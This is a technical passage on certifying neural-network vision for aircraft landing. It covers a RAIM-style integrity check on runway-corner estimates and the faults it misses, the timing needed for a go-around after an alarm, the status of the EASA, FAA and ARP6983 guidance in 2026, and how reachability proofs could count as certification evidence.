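A satellite navigation receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. With more than four, it can check whether all the measurements fit a single position, and if they don't, at least one is faulty. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin and colleagues apply it to runway corners:

1. Fit a pose to the four corners, giving less weight to those with larger predicted uncertainty.
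2. Calculate where the corners should appear from that pose.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its predicted standard deviation, then square the results and add them up to get a score S.
4. Reject the estimate if S is above a threshold.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and a pose has six numbers, which leaves two independent checks. If the predicted uncertainties are correct, S follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a good image exceeds a threshold T with probability

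P(S > T) = e^(−T/2)

A threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in 1,000. If each landing uses 1,000 images with independent errors, 63% of good landings would have at least one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to about one landing in 1,000 would require a threshold of 27.6, which would also allow larger faults to go undetected. The published pseudocode reverses the comparison and would reject the most consistent estimates, but the text describes the correct rule.

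To test the check, Valentin and colleagues reproduced an error in which their network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They applied the same shift in every validation image, and the resulting scores were clearly separated from those of normal predictions. They tested only this size of error, so the result doesn't show how small an error the check can detect.

The pinhole example suggests that the check depends heavily on the view. From 1,000 m before a 3,000 m runway, moving the far end 184 m closer shifts each far corner by about 0.2 pixels sideways and 0.6 vertically. A slightly different height and pitch can account for the vertical shift, so with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the score would rise by only about 0.1. The check would miss the fault, but the fault would change the estimated height by less than a metre.

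A more harmful error can also pass the check. Suppose the network places both near corners 5 pixels too far out. A pose 200 m closer to the runway than the true one, 12 m lower and tilted by 0.14° matches all four predicted corners to within 0.3 pixels, so the score is again about 0.1. A radio altimeter could expose the height error over flat ground.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, those corners fit a valid pose perfectly, so the check accepts them. More keypoints would help with some of the other faults. The 16 keypoints of the Boeing network that Kouvaros and colleagues analysed would give 26 independent checks instead of two, but they would still fit a valid pose if the network marked a parallel runway with the same markings.

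### What must happen after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can still do something safe. Let B be the set of states from which a fallback, such as a climb away from the runway (a go-around), is proved to avoid every obstacle. If detecting a fault and switching to the fallback takes at most d seconds, the requirement is

Reach_fault(S, t) ⊆ B, for every t from 0 to d

Here S is the set of states in which the fault could begin, and Reach_fault is the set of states the aircraft can reach while it still follows the faulty estimate. A proof for the fallback alone is therefore not enough, because the fallback may have to start from any state in Reach_fault.

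Suppose an airliner descends a 3° path at 70 m/s, losing 3.7 m of height per second. If the system takes 3 seconds to detect a fault and switch to a go-around, and the aircraft sinks another 10 m before it starts to climb, it loses 21 m. A go-around therefore cannot keep the aircraft off the ground if the fault begins below 21 m. Below that height, the system needs a second position source good enough to finish the landing. Replacing a bad estimate with a fixed value, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry's certified estimator does, helps only if the fixed value is accurate enough at that height.

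The fallback must not depend on the estimate that the monitor rejected, and the aircraft must have enough fuel or battery charge to use it. Glare could trigger the same alarm on the next approach, so a go-around also requires an alternative, such as another runway or another means of landing.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes Collins Aerospace's tests of this kind of switching for collision avoidance. Monitoring software predicted the paths proposed by a neural network and a backup planner, then chose between them. The tests included a deliberately defective network.

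### Where the rules stand in October 2026

The main European rules for AI in aircraft are still proposals, and the joint industry standard is still a draft. Issue 2 of the AI Concept Paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in March 2024, gives guidance on systems that assist people or share tasks with them (EASA, 2026). A landing display for a pilot would belong to the first group. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be absent (EASA, 2026). This could include an air taxi that lands without a pilot. The consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA still described the document as a proposal in a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

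The concept papers are guidance, not law, but EASA says in its AI roadmap that it already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

EASA's rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

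The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but does not give applicants an approved method for certifying a neural network. It treats systems that finish learning before they enter service separately from those that continue to learn in use. Daedalean's network belongs to the first group because its weights stay fixed in flight. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance and are adapting existing safety principles instead of replacing them.

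A committee formed in 2019 is writing the joint standard, which is called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at the European standards body EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning due in June 2027. Applicants therefore cannot yet claim compliance with a published version.

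### How a reachability result could count as evidence

Conventional software certification traces each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Cofer explains that this doesn't work for a neural network, because no single weight or line of code corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute doesn't help either, since testing a few images can execute every line of the network's code without showing how the network responds to other images.

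Reachability analysis can provide part of the missing link between the network's requirements and the aircraft's. When a closed-loop proof relies on a perception contract, that contract becomes a requirement on the network, which engineers can trace back to the requirement that the aircraft touch down inside the landing region.

The standard DO-333 explains how formal methods can replace some reviews and tests of aircraft software. It requires the method to be sound and the applicant to justify every assumption in the analysis. A sound proof about a network or closed loop could follow the same principles, although DO-333 was written for conventional software, not trained networks. The reachtubes that Bansal and colleagues fitted to ten flights would not qualify as formal analysis because the fitting method is not sound, but they could support a safety case as simulation results.

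EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods for neural networks in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. According to EASA's summary, formal methods can help meet certification objectives on a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. In Cofer's account of the draft standard, stability concerns small changes around training examples, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. Generalisation, a further objective, concerns new inputs between the training examples. The pixel-change proofs by Kouvaros and colleagues are evidence of stability, but they provide little evidence of generalisation, which a landing at a new airport mostly tests.

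The project's practical example was a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, for ground maintenance. It involved no camera or closed loop. EASA concluded that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. In 2023, Cofer judged that networks with a few simple inputs might satisfy even the strictest certification level, but that complex networks, including those that process images, could not yet do so.

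For a landing system, the proof would need four kinds of supporting evidence.

To validate the model, real flights must show that its images, movements and sensor errors cover those that occur in the air. Daedalean's database error shows that the model must also cover errors in stored runway data. The reference measurements must be more accurate than the limit they are meant to confirm. The GPS track in Florida was not accurate enough to confirm a 3 m limit.

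The proof must cover the whole declared operational design domain, or the applicant must have other evidence for the rest. Li and colleagues' verified starting positions, for example, cover only about 4% of the width of Bougacha and colleagues' domain at the same distance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for defining the domain and choosing its training data, but that no regulatory guideline yet specifies the tools and methods for meeting them.

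EASA may not require a verification tool to be qualified if someone independently verifies all its results. Otherwise, the applicant must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A simulated crash can easily be checked by rerunning the flight, but a "safe" verdict covers infinitely many flights, so it needs either a qualified tool or a separate program that checks the proof. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's published pseudocode, for example, had an error that could make it return "safe" after a cell had failed.

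The evidence must link the analysed network to the one flown, because engineers often convert a trained network for the onboard computer, for instance by rounding its weights, and the conversion can change its outputs. NASA (2024) includes this conversion step in its evidence for learned components. If a proof limits the change in the lateral-offset estimate to 0.5 m for every image, the 3 m error limit becomes 3.5 m, and the bound after 20 steps rises from 5.1 m to 5.5 m. The link must also cover the software that crops and resizes the camera image, because changing that software alters the network's input even if the weights stay the same.
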